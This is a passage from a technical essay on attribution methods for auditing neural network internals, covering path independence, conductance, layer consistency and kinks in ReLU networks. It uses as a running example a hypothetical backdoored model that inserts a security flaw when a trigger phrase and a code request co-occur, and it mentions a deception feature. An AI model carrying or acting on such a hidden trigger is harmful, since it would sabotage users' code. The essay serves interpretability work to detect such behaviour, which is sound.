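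After the change, the requirements add up to 36, which is three times 12, and the only possible credits are 3, 0, 0, 6 and 3. Components 2 and 4 each lose 1, even though the only change was a rise in the outputs of groups containing them. Every stable rule must lower their credits in this way. The Shapley-Shubik rule would raise both credits, but its credits are not always stable. The conflict also applies to networks, because the example is a non-decreasing function of five switches. But giving up core stability matters less for an auditor than for a telephone company, because components cannot leave a network.

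Péter Csóka and Miklós Pintér proved a similar impossibility for dividing a bank's financial risk among its portfolios. With the usual measures of risk, no rule satisfies core stability, equal treatment of interchangeable portfolios, and strong monotonicity (called consistency in SHAP) together.

*Explaining Risks* (Chen, 2025) shows that linearity is incompatible with completeness and the dummy axiom when the quantity to be divided is a risk measured by a standard deviation. Suppose two uncorrelated assets have returns with standard deviations of 3 and 4. For a portfolio with just one of them, completeness and the dummy axiom assign the whole risk to that asset. Linearity then requires credits of 3 and 4 for the combined portfolio. These sum to 7, but completeness requires them to sum to the portfolio's standard deviation, which is 5. The Shapley value of the combined risk gives credits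 of 2 and 3.

The same problem arises when an auditor wants to explain how much a network's output varies across prompts. Friedman and Moulin's theorem assumes additivity, so it applies to the output on a single input or to an average over inputs, but not to a standard deviation.

### Do the uniqueness results hold for networks?

An impossibility result about cost functions also applies to networks if the attribution rule satisfies a mild condition, non-decreasing positivity. An attribution rule has to handle non-decreasing functions with a baseline of zero, and a rule that meets this condition is a cost sharing rule on those functions. It therefore can't satisfy any set of axioms that no cost sharing rule satisfies.

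In 2011, Sun and Sundararajan wrote that it was unclear whether the uniqueness characterisations of the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik rules still hold for attribution, although they suspected that suitably modified versions would.

Some modification is needed because demands only rise from zero, while activations can also fall below their baselines. Suppose a rule first moves the rising components to their actual values, one at a time in random order, and then moves the falling ones in the same way. In a cost problem nothing falls, so this is the Shapley-Shubik rule. In attribution, the rule still satisfies additivity, the dummy axiom and demand monotonicity, treats components alike, and is unaffected by changes to a component's units or zero point. But for x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 1) and actual values of (1, 0), it gives credits of 1 and −1, while the Shapley-Shubik rule gives 0.5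 and −0.5.

Whether this alternative is allowed depends on the exact wording of scale invariance. Sun and Sundararajan's version covers only positive scaling factors, so it allows the alternative. Sundararajan and Najmi's version covers any factor, and it excludes the alternative because a negative factor turns a falling component into a rising one. Their version, together with linearity and non-decreasing positivity, lets us convert every smooth attribution problem into a cost sharing problem, as in the repaired path theorem. Friedman and Moulin's characterisations of the Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley rules then hold for smooth networks too. The serial rule is not scale invariant, so its characterisation needs a separate axiom for shifting the zero point and reversing the sign.

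Sun and Sundararajan's random-order result also requires credits to be continuous as a component approaches zero. Without this condition, a rule could move component 1 before component 2 when component 3 is active, and reverse the order when component 3 is exactly zero. For x₁x₂, all the credit would then jump between components 1 and 2 when component 3 reached zero, even though component 3 has no effect on the function. An auditor would often encounter such jumps, because learned features are usually designed to be exactly zero on most inputs. The condition may be only a technicality in cost sharing, where few customers order nothing.

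The theorems also require a rule to satisfy its axioms for every possible function, while an auditor usually has only one network to inspect. Sun and Sundararajan point out that several rules may satisfy the same axioms on a particular function. Integrated gradients could therefore be demand monotone for the features and inputs that matter in an audit, even though it isn't in general. An auditor can check this by raising one feature's activation in small steps, holding the rest of the layer fixed, and recomputing the feature's credit at each step. If the output keeps rising while the credit falls, integrated gradients violates demand monotonicity on this network, as it does on x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂).

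## Do credits agree across steps and across layers?

When an auditor edits a prompt twice and uses integrated gradients to compute credits for each edit, the credits do not always add up to those for the whole change. Any rule that makes them always add up has to give credit to components that did not change. Integrated gradients can also give inconsistent credits in two successive layers, even though each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before.

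### A change made in two steps

If the activations move from a to b and then to c, the output changes by f(b) − f(a) and then by f(c) − f(b), which add up to f(c) − f(a) wherever b is. Path methods are complete, so the sums of their credits agree too, but the individual credits may not.

Economists call the missing property path independence. Moulin introduced it in 1987 for surplus sharing, the problem of dividing a sum of money among people who start with different amounts. Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2021), in *Constrained welfare egalitarianism in surplus-sharing problems*, write it as

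s(x, t + t′) = s(x, t) + s(x + s(x, t), t′)

Here x lists what people have, t and t′ are two sums of money, and s lists the shares. Dividing t + t′ all at once must give the same result as dividing t, updating everyone's holdings, and then dividing t′.

In one of their examples, four people have 1, 3, 8 and 0 units of money, and there are 8 more units to share. A rule that always raises the poorest first gives them 3, 1, 0 and 4, which leaves everyone who receives money with 4. If the money arrives in two instalments of 4, the rule gives them 1.5, 0, 0 and 2.5, then 1.5, 1, 0 and 1.5, which add up to the same totals. Equal sharing also gives the same totals either way. A rule that divides half the money equally and half in proportion to holdings does not, because the first instalment changes the proportions used for the second.

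For attribution, let φ(a→b) be the list of credits when the activations move from a to b. Path independence then requires, for all a, b and c,

φ(a→c) = φ(a→b) + φ(b→c)

This condition is harder to satisfy than Moulin's version, because two activations can go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along many paths, while a sum of money can only grow from 0 to 8 through the amounts in between.

Suppose component 1 detects a trigger phrase, component 2 detects that the user wants code, and a model inserts a security flaw only when both are active, so the output is x₁x₂. An auditor starts with a prompt that activates neither component, adds the trigger phrase, and then adds the request for code, which takes the activations from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1). As before, moving component 1 first gives credits of (0, 1), while applying integrated gradients directly to the whole change gives (1/2, 1/2).

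### Why no rule avoids the conflict

The problem also affects rules other than integrated gradients. Suppose a rule satisfies path independence and completeness, and gives zero credit to any component whose value stays the same. Suppose also that only components 1 and 2 change, the first from a₁ to b₁ and the second from a₂ to b₂.

- If component 1 moves first, it is the only one that changes in that step, so by completeness it gets f(b₁, a₂) − f(a₁, a₂). It gets nothing in the next step.
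- If component 2 moves first, component 1 gets nothing until the next step, when it gets f(b₁, b₂) − f(a₁, b₂).

By path independence, both amounts equal component 1's credit for the direct change, so they equal each other. The effect of moving component 1 is therefore the same whether component 2 is at a₂ or b₂. This holds for every pair of components, for all their values, and wherever the others are fixed, so no component's effect depends on any other component. Moving the components away from zero one at a time then gives

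f(x) = f(0) + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

where gᵢ(xᵢ) is the change in output when component i alone moves from 0 to xᵢ. The function has to be a sum of one-component functions. For such a function the three requirements are easy to meet, by giving component i the credit gᵢ(bᵢ) − gᵢ(aᵢ).

This proof uses neither additivity nor the dummy axiom, so dropping them does not remove the conflict. Unlike most cost sharing theorems, it also applies to one function at a time, so the conflict arises even in a single network if its components interact and the auditor can set them to any combination of values.

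Zero credit for unchanged components is hard to give up, because every average of monotone path methods has this property. By the repaired version of Friedman's theorem, any rule that satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity is such an average. It therefore violates path independence on every smooth function whose components interact.

### How large the disagreement can be

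For two components and a smooth function, the size of the disagreement has a simple formula. Draw two monotone paths between the same endpoints in a plot with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, and suppose that one path stays above the other. Green's theorem, which relates an integral around a loop to an integral over the area inside it, gives

component 1's credit on the upper path − its credit on the lower path = ∬ ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ dx₁dx₂

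with the double integral taken over the region between the paths. The mixed derivative measures how strongly the two components interact. For x₁x₂ it is 1 everywhere, and the triangle between the diagonal and the route through (1, 0) has an area of 1/2, which is exactly the credit that moved. A stop close to the straight line makes little difference unless the interaction is strong there.

Stops far from the line are common when people explain changes in business data. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley and Aumann-Shapley credits to explain why a measure changed between two dates. In its main example, requests to an online service rise from 70 to 150 and successes from 50 to 100, so the success rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7%. The Aumann-Shapley rule credits the additional successes with +47.6 percentage points and the additional requests with −52.4.

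Suppose someone takes an extra reading after the service has logged the new requests but before it has recorded any new successes. The rate is then 50/150, or 33.3%. Explaining the two intervals separately gives −38.1 for the requests and +33.3 for the successes. The total is still −4.8, but the extra reading has shrunk the credit for the requests by more than a quarter.

If every stop lies on the straight line, integrated gradients does add up, because the pieces of the line join to form the whole. The Shapley-Shubik rule fails even then. For x₁²x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the credits depend on the number of equal steps along the diagonal:

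| Number of steps | Shapley-Shubik | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 and 0.500 | 0.667 and 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.667 and 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.665 and 0.335 | 0.667 and 0.333 |

With N steps, the Shapley-Shubik rule gives component 1 a total of 2/3 − 1/(6N²), which approaches the Aumann-Shapley credit as the steps get smaller.

### Measuring everything from one baseline

There is a way to keep path independence and completeness. Choose a fixed baseline, compute the credits for a and for b relative to it, and subtract:

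φ(a→b) = φ(baseline→b) − φ(baseline→a)

Suppose the credit for a step from a to b is the credit from a fixed baseline to b minus the credit from that baseline to a. The intermediate terms then cancel when we add up successive steps, so the credits always agree. Every path-independent rule has this form, because path independence requires the credit from the baseline to b to equal the credit from the baseline to a plus the credit from a to b. Any rule whose credits add up over all possible steps therefore uses a fixed baseline, explicitly or implicitly.

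The drawback is that an unchanged component can receive credit. With a baseline of (0, 0), the credits for x₁x₂ are (0, 0) at (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) at (1, 1). The difference for the second step is (1/2, 1/2), so the trigger-phrase detector gets half the credit for a step in which it stayed at 1. This is defensible, since the request for code has an effect only because the trigger phrase is present. But the amount depends on the baseline. If component 1's baseline value is c, its credit for this step is (1 − c)/2, which is 1/4 when c = 0.5 and zero when c = 1.

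The subtraction is itself a path method, whose path runs straight from a to the baseline and then straight to b. Such a path is usually not monotone, so the credits can have surprising signs. In the earlier example, only a deception feature fired more strongly, and the output rose. Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline of zero gives that feature a credit of −0.16 for the change and gives the unchanged component +0.56.

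Chen's remedy of using the earlier input as the baseline avoids this problem but loses path independence. An auditor who wants to know what changed between two prompts should probably accept that loss and avoid adding up the results over a series of prompts. A fixed baseline is better for a running total over many prompts, as long as nobody reads the difference between two entries as the effect of the components that changed.

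Game theory has a related requirement for games played over time, called time consistency: a division agreed at the start must still hold when the players reconsider it later. According to *TempShap* (2026), Time Consistent SHAP applies this idea to forecasts by computing Shapley values separately for each initial stretch of a time series.

### Following the input through the network

Steps also matter inside a network, because changing the input moves a hidden layer's activations along a path, which a researcher can follow or ignore.

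Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, follow it. They start with integrated gradients for the inputs and work out how much of each input's credit flows through each neuron of a hidden layer. Let H be the part of the network that computes the layer's activations from the input, and G the part that computes the output from those activations. The flow from input i through neuron j is

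(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂Hⱼ × ∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ dt

with both derivatives evaluated as the input moves in a straight line from x′ to x. These flows form a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. By the chain rule, each row adds up to the input's ordinary integrated gradients credit. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the sum of a column the neuron's conductance. The conductances in any hidden layer add up to the total change in output, so completeness holds for every layer.

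A measure that doesn't multiply by the change in a neuron's activation can give the neuron credit with the wrong sign. Internal influence, an earlier measure, averages only the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron. If a neuron computes −x and the output equals the neuron's activation, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The neuron's conductance is therefore −1, but its internal influence is +1.

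Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. They found that 5 to 10 filters accounted for the classification of a given image. They also selected filters by average conductance and trained new classifiers on those filters alone to distinguish five kinds of object. Over four such tasks, classifiers with five filters were right 69% of the time, compared with 57% when the filters were chosen by gradient times activation and 49% when they were chosen by internal influence.

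The original computation needed custom software and scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified it by moving the sum over inputs inside the integral. If H(t) is the layer's activations at time t, the conductance of neuron j becomes

∫₀¹ ∂G/∂Hⱼ (H(t)) × Hⱼ′(t) dt

This is the formula for a path method in the hidden layer. The input moves in a straight line, and the path is whatever route the activations take in response. A program can approximate the integral by moving the input in small steps, multiplying each neuron's change in activation by the gradient at that step, and adding up the products.

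The alternative, described at the start, draws a new straight line in the hidden layer between the baseline activations and the actual ones. It uses the earlier layers only to compute the two endpoints.

### A network where the two methods disagree

A small network shows how far apart the answers can be. It has one input x, which goes from 0 to 2, and two hidden units:

- H₁ = min(x, 1)
- H₂ = max(x − 1, 0)

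The output is H₁ × H₂. Both units go from 0 to 1, and so does the output.

As x goes from 0 to 1, unit 1 rises to 1 while unit 2 stays at 0, so the output stays at 0. As x goes from 1 to 2, unit 2 rises while unit 1 stays at 1, and the output rises to 1. The conductances are therefore 0 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2. The activations pass through (1, 0), as they did when the auditor edited the prompt in two steps.

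| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0 | 1 |
| Straight line in the hidden layer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output lost by ablating the unit | 1 | 1 |

Conductance gives no credit to a unit without which there would be no output. That is a serious failure for an auditor looking for parts of a network that contribute to harmful behaviour. Conductance also depends on details that make no difference to the rest of the network. Swapping the two units' formulas leaves the baseline activations, the actual activations and the remaining computation unchanged, but the conductances become 1 and 0.

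The straight line has a weakness too, because it passes through states that no input produces. Halfway along it, both units are at 0.5, but unit 2 is inactive until unit 1 has reached 1. The credits of one half come entirely from these impossible states. Conductance uses only states that some input produces, although in a large network the inputs halfway between a baseline and a real image may be odd too. Ablating unit 1 while unit 2 stays at 1 also creates an impossible state, so the same objection applies to the ablation results.

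Conductance can also give nonzero credit to a neuron whose value is the same at the baseline and at the input. Suppose x goes from 0 to 1, unit 2 equals x, and unit 1 rises steadily from 0 to 1 by x = 1/2, then falls steadily back to 0. The output is the product of the two units, which is 0 at both ends. Unit 1 gains some credit as it rises, but loses more as it falls because unit 2 is larger by then. Its conductance is −1/2, and unit 2's is +1/2. A straight path in the hidden layer would give both units zero. Paths through the hidden layer need not be monotone, and Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that non-monotone path methods are useful. That may be true for tracing how an input had its effect, but −1/2 is a strange credit for a neuron whose value at the input equals its baseline value.

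The straight-line method approximates conductance if we change the input in many small steps, draw a new straight line in the hidden layer for each step, and add up the credits. As the steps shrink, the lines approach the activations' actual path, and the total approaches the conductance. In the two-unit network, a single stop at x = 1 changes the straight-line credits from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1). The methods disagree because they follow different paths through the hidden layer, which is another failure of path independence.

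The methods therefore agree whenever the path doesn't matter, which is the case if the output is a sum of separate effects of the neurons. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that if the output is a weighted sum of the neurons, each neuron's conductance is its weight times its change in activation, and the straight line gives the same result. This is often how a network's last hidden layer feeds into its output scores. The choice of method matters more in earlier layers, where later computations still combine the neurons. The methods also agree if the activations move in a straight line, as they do when the network up to that layer is linear.

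### Passing credit back one layer at a time

A third approach works backwards from the output. It divides the output among the units in the last layer, then divides each unit's credit among the units that feed into it, and continues until it reaches the inputs. Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, does this with approximate Shapley values.

Sundararajan and Najmi object that the result depends on how someone has written the network. Their example is x₁x₂x₃, with each input going from 0 to 1. One network first computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies it by x₃. The last multiplication has two factors, which get 1/2 each, and x₁ and x₂ then share the half that belongs to their product. Another network computes x₂x₃ first:

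| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer, computing (x₁x₂)x₃ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Layer by layer, computing x₁(x₂x₃) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of the whole function | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The two networks compute the same function, and that function is symmetric in its three inputs, so the layer-by-layer credits violate both implementation invariance and symmetry. Using integrated gradients instead of the Shapley value at each layer gives the same credits.

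In this example, conductance gives credits that agree across layers. In the first network, the product x₁x₂ equals t² when each input equals t, so its conductance is ∫₀¹ t × 2t dt = 2/3. The conductance of x₃ is ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3. The product's credit equals the total credit of x₁ and x₂ when we apply integrated gradients to the inputs. The same holds for x₂x₃ in the other network.

A fresh straight line in the hidden layer gives x₃ a credit of 1/2, although x₃ gets 1/3 as an input and the first network merely copies it into the hidden layer. One might hope for a better rule that avoids this without following the activations, but four reasonable requirements rule it out:

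- Credits in every layer are complete.
- Interchangeable components with the same baseline and actual values get equal credit.
- Credits in a layer depend only on that layer's baseline and actual activations and on the function that the rest of the network computes from them.
- A component that the network copies from one layer to the next has the same credit in both.

In the hidden layer of the first network, x₃ and the product x₁x₂ are interchangeable, so x₃ gets 1/2 there and also 1/2 as an input. By the same argument, x₁ gets 1/2 in the network that computes x₂x₃ first, and x₂ gets 1/2 in a network that computes x₁x₃ first. These three input credits add up to 3/2, but they must add up to 1.

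Each method has a different drawback. Under conductance, a layer's credits can depend on the computation before that layer, so an indispensable unit can receive no credit. With fresh straight lines, a copied component's credit can change between layers. With layer-by-layer methods, the input credits can depend on the network's internal arrangement. The fresh straight line seems the least harmful choice for inspecting a single layer, but an auditor who uses it shouldn't treat credit as a quantity that can be traced from one layer to the next.

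Sometimes nobody can look at the whole network at once. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, consider a bank whose loan model uses a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. None of the companies wants to share its model. In their method the bank computes the credit for each score and sends it to the company concerned. That company then divides it among its own inputs, in proportion to their contributions to the change in the score. The calculation for each input is

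credit of input = (input's contribution to the change in the score) × (credit of the score) / (change in the score)

The paper proves that the credits add up to the full change in the output at every stage, but acknowledges that the method does not guarantee implementation invariance. It suggests using the method mainly for debugging and generating scientific hypotheses. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends slower methods that satisfy the axioms, or models simple enough to understand directly.

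When the score has not changed from the baseline, the formula would divide by zero, so the method sets the result to zero. Suppose a long credit history raises an applicant's score by 20 points relative to the baseline, and a missed payment lowers it by 20. The score is the same as at the baseline, so both inputs get zero credit for the loan decision. If the score is the sum of the two effects, integrated gradients applied to the whole system would give them opposite credits, as long as the loan model responds to the score at that point. Chen and colleagues average over many baselines, so an exact match with one baseline's score will rarely determine the result.

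Agreement across layers can also be an axiom for methods that credit connections instead of components. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) calls this axiom boundary consistency.

### Why baselines in successive layers do not match

Everything so far assumes that each layer's baseline is the set of activations the network computes from the same baseline input. Researchers often choose each layer's baseline separately instead, usually zero or the average activation over some set of prompts, and then even the total credit may differ between layers.

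Suppose a component z in one layer is −2 on half of all prompts and 2 on the other half. A neuron in the next layer computes max(z, 0), and the output is ten times that neuron's activation. On a prompt where z is 2, the neuron's activation is 2 and the output is 20.

- The average of z is 0. At that baseline the neuron is at 0 and so is the output, so the credit in the first layer is 20.
- The average activation of the neuron is 1. At that baseline the output is 10, so the credit in the second layer is 10.

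Each credit is complete relative to its own baseline, but the totals differ between the two layers because the average output of a nonlinear function generally differs from its output at the average input. An auditor who compared the raw credits would conclude that z matters twice as much as the neuron, even though z affects the output only through that neuron.

Zero baselines have a similar problem. Neurons usually add a constant, called a bias, to their weighted inputs. If the neuron computes max(z + 1, 0), setting z to zero puts the neuron at 1. On the same prompt the output is now 30, and the credits are 20 in the first layer and 30 in the second. Treating the bias as one more component that rises from zero restores the missing 10. That doesn't work for every activation function. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, equals 1/2 at zero, so sigmoid neurons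 output 1/2 when everything before them, including any biases, is zero.

The simplest remedy is to choose one baseline input and run it through the network. Conductance does this automatically, and Chen and colleagues do it in their method. Researchers who want to compare against an average can run many baseline inputs through the network, compute credits relative to each, and then average the credits. In the first example this gives 10 in both layers, because half the baselines have an output of 0 and half have an output of 20. Lundstrom and colleagues state the corresponding form of completeness, in which credits add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines.

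The total still depends on which inputs go into the average. Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex received much of the credit. When they compared him with other older men, his sex received none, his age received less, and his physical activity received much more.

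## What happens where a network's function has kinks?

The Aumann-Shapley formula uses the function's partial derivatives at almost every point of the path. In many networks some of these derivatives do not exist, so a path and a baseline do not always determine the credits. These networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on only positive inputs, so its slope is 0 below zero, 1 above zero and undefined at zero. If a network's only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, its function is piecewise linear, made of flat pieces joined at kinks.

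### Crossing a kink and running along one

The credits are still well defined when the path only crosses a kink. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) with values 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, both partial derivatives along the straight line are 0 up to the halfway point and 1 after it, so the credits are 2.5 and 0.5. The derivatives don't exist at the halfway point, but a single point adds nothing to an integral. The shipping costs of the two depots work the same way, with one set of marginal costs for each half of the line.

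Samet and colleagues proved that the Aumann-Shapley rule is still the only one that satisfies the five classical axioms on a class of functions that includes all such shipping costs. The proof relies on each kink lying where a weighted sum of the demands, with no negative weights, reaches a fixed amount. Such a sum rises steadily along the line, so the line meets each kink only once.

Neurons often have negative weights. If a neuron's input is x₁ − x₂, its kink is the set of points where x₁ = x₂, which includes the whole straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A network can use such a neuron to compute the smaller of two numbers:

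min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The partial derivatives of this function are (1, 0) where x₁ is smaller and (0, 1) where x₂ is smaller. Neither derivative exists on the diagonal, so the Aumann-Shapley formula leaves the credits at (1, 1) undefined.

Software still returns credits, because the common libraries set the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. The credits at (1, 1) are then 1 and 0. Writing the same function as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) changes them to 0 and 1. Both pairs of credits sum to the output, so an auditor who checks only completeness will not notice the problem.

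The Shapley-Shubik rule needs no derivatives and always splits min(x₁, x₂) equally, because whichever component switches on second raises the output from zero to its final value. For values of 5 and 1, Sundararajan and Najmi report credits of 2.5 and −1.5, and they interpret the negative credit as the second component lowering the minimum. By their own definition, both credits should be 1/2, and the rule cannot give negative credit for a function that never decreases. Their figures result from leaving an absent component out of the minimum instead of setting it to zero, so that the first component alone has an output of 5. The mistake may have gone unnoticed because the figures still add up to 1, the correct total.

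### The Mertens mechanism

The obvious way to repair the Aumann-Shapley rule is to average the slopes of the flat pieces on either side of the line, but it is hard to choose the weights when many pieces meet there. Haimanko proved that the five classical axioms determine the weights, since exactly one rule satisfies them all on continuous, non-decreasing piecewise linear cost functions. Haimanko named this rule the Mertens mechanism, after a value for games with kinks that Jean-François Mertens published in 1988.

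With a baseline of zero, the credit of component i is

φᵢ = xᵢ × E[ ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(tx; d) dt ]

Here E is the average over random directions d, and ∂ᵢf(tx; d) is the partial derivative just beside the point tx, on the side towards which d points. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw an independent random number Xᵢ for each component from the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails.
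2. Multiply each number by the component's value to get the direction d = (x₁X₁, …, xₙXₙ).
3. Move a tiny distance from the line in that direction. This almost always leads into the interior of a flat piece, where the partial derivatives exist.
4. Average the partial derivative for component i along the line and over many draws, then multiply by xᵢ.

For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), the direction is (X₁, X₂). Half the time X₁ is smaller, and the direction leads to the side where the derivatives are (1, 0). The other half, it leads to the side where they are (0, 1), so each component gets 1/2. Where the line only crosses kinks without running along them, all directions give the same derivatives at almost every point, and the mechanism reduces to the Aumann-Shapley rule.

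The Cauchy distribution's lack of a mean doesn't matter here, because the calculation uses only the direction of d. A program can shrink each draw to a tiny length, shift the whole line by the shrunken draw, and compute integrated gradients on the shifted line.

### Why the random numbers must be Cauchy

In the two-component example, any distribution that treats opposite directions alike gives the same answer. The choice of distribution matters when several kinks meet along the line, as they do for min(x₁, x₂, x₃) at (1, 1, 1). By symmetry, each component gets 1/3. If a larger dictionary splits the first component into two features, each with value 1/2, that affect the output only through their sum, aggregation consistency requires the two features to receive 1/3 in total.

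The pair's total displacement is now (X₁ + X₂)/2. The average of two independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them, so the chance that the pair's sum is the smallest of the three remains 1/3. With normally distributed numbers, averaging makes the displacement less variable, so it is less often the smallest. The pair's credit would fall to 0.304, and the parts' combined credit would approach 0.25 as the dictionary split the component into a larger number of equal parts.

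Haimanko (2002), in *Payoffs in Nondifferentiable Perfectly Competitive TU Economies*, shows that no other distribution works. A component can split in any proportion, so for every α between 0 and 1, the mixture αX₁ + (1 − α)X₂ must have the same distribution as X₁ alone. Apart from constants, only Cauchy variables have this property. The proof does not need to assume that the random numbers are independent, because components can split endlessly into interchangeable parts. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence of interchangeable random variables behaves like independent draws from one distribution, which may itself be random.

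Setting the slope of a ReLU at zero to 1/2 gives exactly the Mertens credits if there is only one layer of ReLUs between the components and the output. The output is then a weighted sum of neurons, and each neuron is equally likely to be on either side of its kink. This shortcut fails in deeper networks because it multiplies the average slopes of different layers, and those slopes are not independent. For example, if a network computes min(x₁, x₂) and then takes the minimum of the result and x₃, the shortcut gives credits of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each.

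### A small change that moves all the credit

The Mertens mechanism fills the gap at (1, 1), but the credits on either side of that point are very different:

| Values | Output | Aumann-Shapley | Mertens | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 and 0.99 | 0 and 0.99 | 0.495 and 0.495 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | Undefined | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 and 1.01 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

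At (1, 0.99), the second component is smaller all the way along the line, so it gets all the credit. At (1, 1.01), the first component is smaller and gets all the credit instead. Raising the second component by 0.02 therefore reduces its credit to zero while the output rises slightly, which abruptly violates demand monotonicity.

The jump makes sense in a market. If x₁ counts left gloves and x₂ counts right gloves, min(x₁, x₂) is the number of pairs. When there are slightly more left gloves than right gloves, competition among the many small owners of left gloves drives their price to zero. When the numbers are equal, any split of a pair's value between the two gloves is a competitive outcome, and Haimanko's 2002 paper treats the Mertens value as a principled way to choose one.

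The same behaviour is a nuisance in a network. If the security flaw in the earlier example depended on the weaker of the two detectors' activations, integrated gradients could attribute it entirely to one detector on one prompt and entirely to the other on a nearly identical prompt. No other formula that satisfies the five axioms can prevent this, because min(x₁, x₂) is non-decreasing and piecewise linear, and Haimanko's theorem allows only one rule for such functions.

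Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, proved that jumps like this can keep integrated gradients from being Lipschitz continuous on networks with ReLUs. A method is Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed number K such that moving the input by a distance ε never changes a credit by more than Kε. Their example is |x₁ − x₂| with a baseline of zero. The first component's credit is −1 at (1, 1.01) and +1 at (1, 0.99). The gap stays at 2 however close these two points get to (1, 1), so no K is large enough. The output at both points is only 0.01 because the two components' credits nearly cancel.

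They also proved a bound for smooth functions. Suppose the partial derivative for component i never exceeds M in size, the gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, and component i can vary over a range of length R. Then its credit is Lipschitz continuous with a constant of at most

M + RL/2

The first term covers the change in the component's own value, and the second covers the change in the gradient along the line. The factor of 1/2 appears because the two lines start at the same baseline and separate at a constant rate, so their average distance apart is half the distance between their endpoints.

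Smoothing out a kink does not by itself prevent lopsided credits. Suppose we replace the ReLU in the formula for the minimum with ln(1 + e^(βu))/β, a smooth function of the neuron's input u that approaches a ReLU as β grows. For components between 0 and 1, the bound is then 1 + β/4. When β is 10, the bound is 3.5 and the credits at (1, 0.99) are about 0.49 and 0.51. When β is 1,000, the bound is 251 and the credits are about 0.07 and 0.92, almost as lopsided as with a real kink. So for a language model, we need to know how sharply the activation function bends compared with the differences between activations, not just that the function is smooth.

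Moving the baseline helps more. The straight path from the baseline can run along a flat stretch of a kink only if the baseline lies on that stretch or its extension. For piecewise linear functions, any other baseline makes integrated gradients Lipschitz continuous, with a constant that grows as the baseline approaches a kink. With a baseline of (0, 0.1), the credits for min(x₁, x₂) are 0.91 and 0.08 at (1, 0.99) and 1 and 0 at (1, 1.01). This removes the jump, but the first component now gets nearly all the credit only because it started lower. Zero is a particularly bad baseline for networks without biases, because every ReLU's input is exactly zero there.

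Another common remedy, which Lundstrom and colleagues mention, is to add random noise to the input many times and average the resulting credits. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each component, the credits at (1, 0.99) become about 0.44 and 0.49. They no longer jump, but their sum is about 0.05 less than the actual output, which violates completeness.

### How much of the theorem carries over

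Haimanko's theorem covers functions that never decrease, but a trained network's output can decrease as its inputs increase. We can extend the theorem in the same way as the path theorem, by adding a steep linear function and subtracting its credits afterwards. For example, |x₁ − x₂| equals x₁ + x₂ − 2 min(x₁, x₂). At (1, 1), the linear part and twice the minimum both have credits of 1 and 1. Subtracting gives |x₁ − x₂| credits of 0 and 0, halfway between the values on either side of the kink.

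The extension again requires non-decreasing positivity, along with a form of scale invariance that allows shifting the baseline and reversing a component's sign. Under those conditions, the Mertens mechanism is the only rule for piecewise linear networks that satisfies the classical axioms. This result covers a case that the repaired path theorem leaves out, because Lundstrom and colleagues had to assume that almost every path has no stretch lying on a kink.

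Haimanko warns that a rule can be unique on a class of functions but not on a smaller class within it. ReLU networks of unlimited size can compute every continuous piecewise linear function, so the theorem applies to them as a group. The theorem may not apply if we require the axioms only for networks of one fixed design.

Most language models also fall outside the theorem, because they are not piecewise linear even when they use ReLUs. Their attention and normalisation layers multiply and divide activations. Nor do they belong to Haimanko's other main class, convex functions whose marginal costs never fall as production expands. The Mertens formula still gives credits for such a model wherever the derivatives beside the line exist. But Haimanko noted in 2002 that nobody knew whether the usual axioms uniquely determine the Mertens value on larger spaces of games with kinks, so for these models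 the formula is a reasonable convention without a uniqueness theorem to support it.

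## Which axioms do current methods for internal components satisfy?

Researchers who study language models rarely compute the Aumann-Shapley or Shapley-Shubik rule exactly, because a model has thousands of components and each calculation requires running it many times. They use methods that need less compute, some of which are named after a rule but lack its properties. The most prominent example is EAP-IG, which applies integrated gradients to the connections inside a network. The usual version does not satisfy completeness, although its users sometimes state that it does.

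### Patching one component at a time

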